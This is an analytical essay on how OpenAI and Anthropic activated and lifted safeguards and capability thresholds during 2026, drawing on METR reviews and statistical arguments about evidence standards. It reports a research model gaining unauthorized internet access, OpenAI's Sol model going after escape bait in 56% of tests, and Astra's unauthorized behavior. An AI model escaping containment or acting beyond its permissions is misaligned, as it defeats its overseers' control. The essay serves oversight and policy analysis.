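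Outsiders could not easily judge whether those safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker had ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and filters and account monitoring would stop some that got past the model, so the true figure could be much lower. *Path to Astra* gives no success rate for attacks against all these layers together.

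### The second OpenAI pause

On 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large run, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited internet access. This time the trigger was an incident, so nobody had to estimate whether a model had reached a capability level.

OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). On 28 September, it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before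 continuing it. The 11-day pause ended on 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Restrictions at OpenAI had therefore gone on and off twice in less than two months. In August, the company had described new network controls meant to prevent a single compromise from giving a model unauthorized internet access. It had also tested Astra with bait modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Astra never went after the bait, whereas Sol had done so in 56% of tests. The September incident may have involved a different model or a system that OpenAI had not yet upgraded, but it still suggests that the company had restarted its most dangerous work before its containment was good enough. Noise in a test score did not cause the reversals, so a higher off-threshold for capability would not have helped. OpenAI needed a more demanding test of its safeguards, preferably by someone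 outside the company, before training resumed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic handled its AI research threshold differently from its biological one. In February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It found it hard to rule out that the model had, but did not activate the requirement as a precaution. Instead, it relied on a promise it had made at the time of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model.

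Anthropic's Risk Report that month argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticized the sample size, framing and limited choice of answers in Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, supported it.

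METR got better access for the August report, but the terms differed by section. For the misalignment section, it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic made no redactions. For the automated research section, METR saw extensive internal data and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed, which they did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

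Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", just below the doubling that the threshold requires. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it.

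METR's Ajeya Cotra took a firmer view of the situation in November and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Her judgement may not conflict with that of her colleagues, who were judging models from July, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the date being assessed.

### Two statements in two days

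On 9 November, Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

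Both statements can be true because the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to doing that. The second is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, which concerns a series of models rather than any single one.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on an index rose from 15 points a year to 29 with the models built so far. That is a factor of 1.93, so the company has not observed a doubling. If it forecast a rise of 32 points over the coming year, a figure invented here for illustration, it would expect a factor of 2.13 and would have met the threshold.

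Anthropic's own experience showed why forecasts should count. On 26 October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might notice an acceleration only afterward, and a week later it added that this had happened before. But forecasts are also the hardest signal for outsiders to check. As Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic also has not announced any conditions under which it would withdraw the determination, although AI forecasts often reverse within months.

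The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from people and models inside the company, and test its models' alignment systematically. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who read only the system card would have concluded that the company was still below the threshold.

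### The pauses reported on 30 November

At the end of November, Amodei disclosed several restrictions that news reports partly conflated. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

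The six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline was a separate measure that applied to pretraining of the next model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

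These reports do not link the pauses to the determination of 10 November. The exit conditions are useful in describing what has to improve, but they don't specify what test result would be good enough. A classifier that blocked 95% of dangerous requests might or might not satisfy the company. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but that promise has no signal, threshold or independent judge.

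The length of a pause is also a poor guide to its effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. By the same modelling, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

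Anthropic did make a more lasting sacrifice in staffing. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delays to cost it much.

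### "Cannot rule out" compared with "shown to be crossed"

The earlier example of noisy test scores, with danger starting at 50 and a standard deviation of 5, shows how far apart these two standards are. At 95% confidence, evaluators can rule out danger only if the reading is below 41.8, and they can show that the model has crossed the threshold only if the reading is above 58.2.

| True level of the model | Chance that "cannot rule out" activates the obligation | Chance that "shown to be crossed" activates it |
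|---|---|---|
| 45 (safe) | 74% | 0.4% |
| 50 (on the threshold) | 95% | 5% |
| 55 (dangerous) | 99.6% | 26% |

A standard that requires proof would miss the dangerous model about three times in four. The precautionary standard almost never misses it but restricts the safe one about three times in four. The better choice depends on how the potential harm compares with the burden of the restriction. A harm hundreds of times as large as the burden of the safeguards would easily justify the false alarms, but it might not justify them if the restriction were a permanent ban on release.

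The standards also give developers opposite incentives for test quality. If evaluators average four readings, the standard deviation falls to 2.5, and the precautionary standard restricts the safe model only 36% of the time instead of 74%. A developer can therefore avoid an unnecessary obligation by testing better. If the rule requires proof, the same improvement raises the chance of catching the dangerous model from 26% to 64%, so a developer that wants to avoid the obligation benefits from keeping its tests poor.

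Anthropic's research threshold is an extreme example. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The ends of that interval are about two-thirds and one and a half times the estimate. With the same relative precision, the lower end would reach 2 only when the estimate reached about 3, so nobody could show a doubling before then. A precautionary rule would apply once the upper end reached 2, at an estimate of about 1.3. Anthropic declared the threshold met at an estimate near 2, between the two standards.

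Requiring proof would have delayed the extra security for Astra by 25 days, until 1 September. The precaution proved justified, but one confirmed case can't show how often such activations are false alarms. For Opus 4 and the two High ratings, the evidence has never settled whether the precautions were justified.

A rule that uses "cannot rule out" also needs to specify a confidence level, because nobody can rule out a danger with complete certainty. Otherwise, a company that wanted to avoid an obligation could say it had ruled out a danger at 80% confidence. Neither company's announcements gave a confidence level. The phrase also creates no gap between the on-threshold and the off-threshold. If an obligation starts when evaluators can't rule out danger and ends when they can, both happen at the same reading, 41.8 in the example. The obligation would switch on and off for a model near that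 level unless the rule also required repeated clean results or a minimum period.

### Whether any company has lifted a safeguard

When a company ended a restriction in these cases, it did so after judging that its protections had improved. No company lifted a safeguard because it had lowered its assessment of what a model could do.

| Restriction | When it applied | What ended it or would end it |
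|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | From 22 May 2025 | Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Until 28 August 2026 | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Reported on 30 November 2026 | Better misuse classifiers |
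| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, with a review in January 2027 | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

Only the first exit depends on a model's abilities, and there is no sign that it has been used. The companies had an opportunity to use it in early 2026, when the large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from AI, but there is no public sign that either company relaxed its biological safeguards in response. Keeping them was reasonable, because the trial was inconclusive and newer models were already more capable than those it tested.

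Even if a study cleared an older model, the company would gain little by removing safeguards that its newer models still needed. Official risk assessments have also mostly gone up. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings in August 2026, and OpenAI's cyber rating went from High to Critical in about six months. Nobody therefore knows whether these companies would handle a real downward reassessment well.

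### Mowshowitz's prediction

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews many of these documents on his blog, predicts that companies will adjust a threshold if they seem to have crossed it harmlessly. This is plausible, because if a model passes the threshold and nothing bad happens, staff will start to see the threshold as too low and the obligation as a burden with no benefit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he complains of a related habit in Anthropic's August report, where he says the company concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

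OpenAI's High ratings count against the prediction so far. The company kept treating its models as High in cybersecurity after February 2026, although no catastrophe had occurred to justify the expense, and it strengthened the safeguards. Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework while the model was near the Critical threshold, but then declared the threshold met under the existing definition.

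On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic also removed one AI research threshold in February 2026 and redefined the other in July, both times when its models were probably close to the threshold. But in November it declared the redefined threshold met, although it could have revised the wording again.

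Anthropic made these changes before declaring a threshold met, not after crossing one without harm. The record therefore better fits the prediction that companies adjust a rule when it is about to apply and the evidence is ambiguous. Mowshowitz could still be right about what happens later, since most of these declarations are less than a year old. Even if no harm occurs, that would not prove the thresholds were too low, because the safeguards may have prevented harm.

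These cases are also a biased sample for testing his claim, because they include only thresholds that a company eventually declared met or could not rule out. If a company quietly raised a threshold before its model reached it, that case would not be included.
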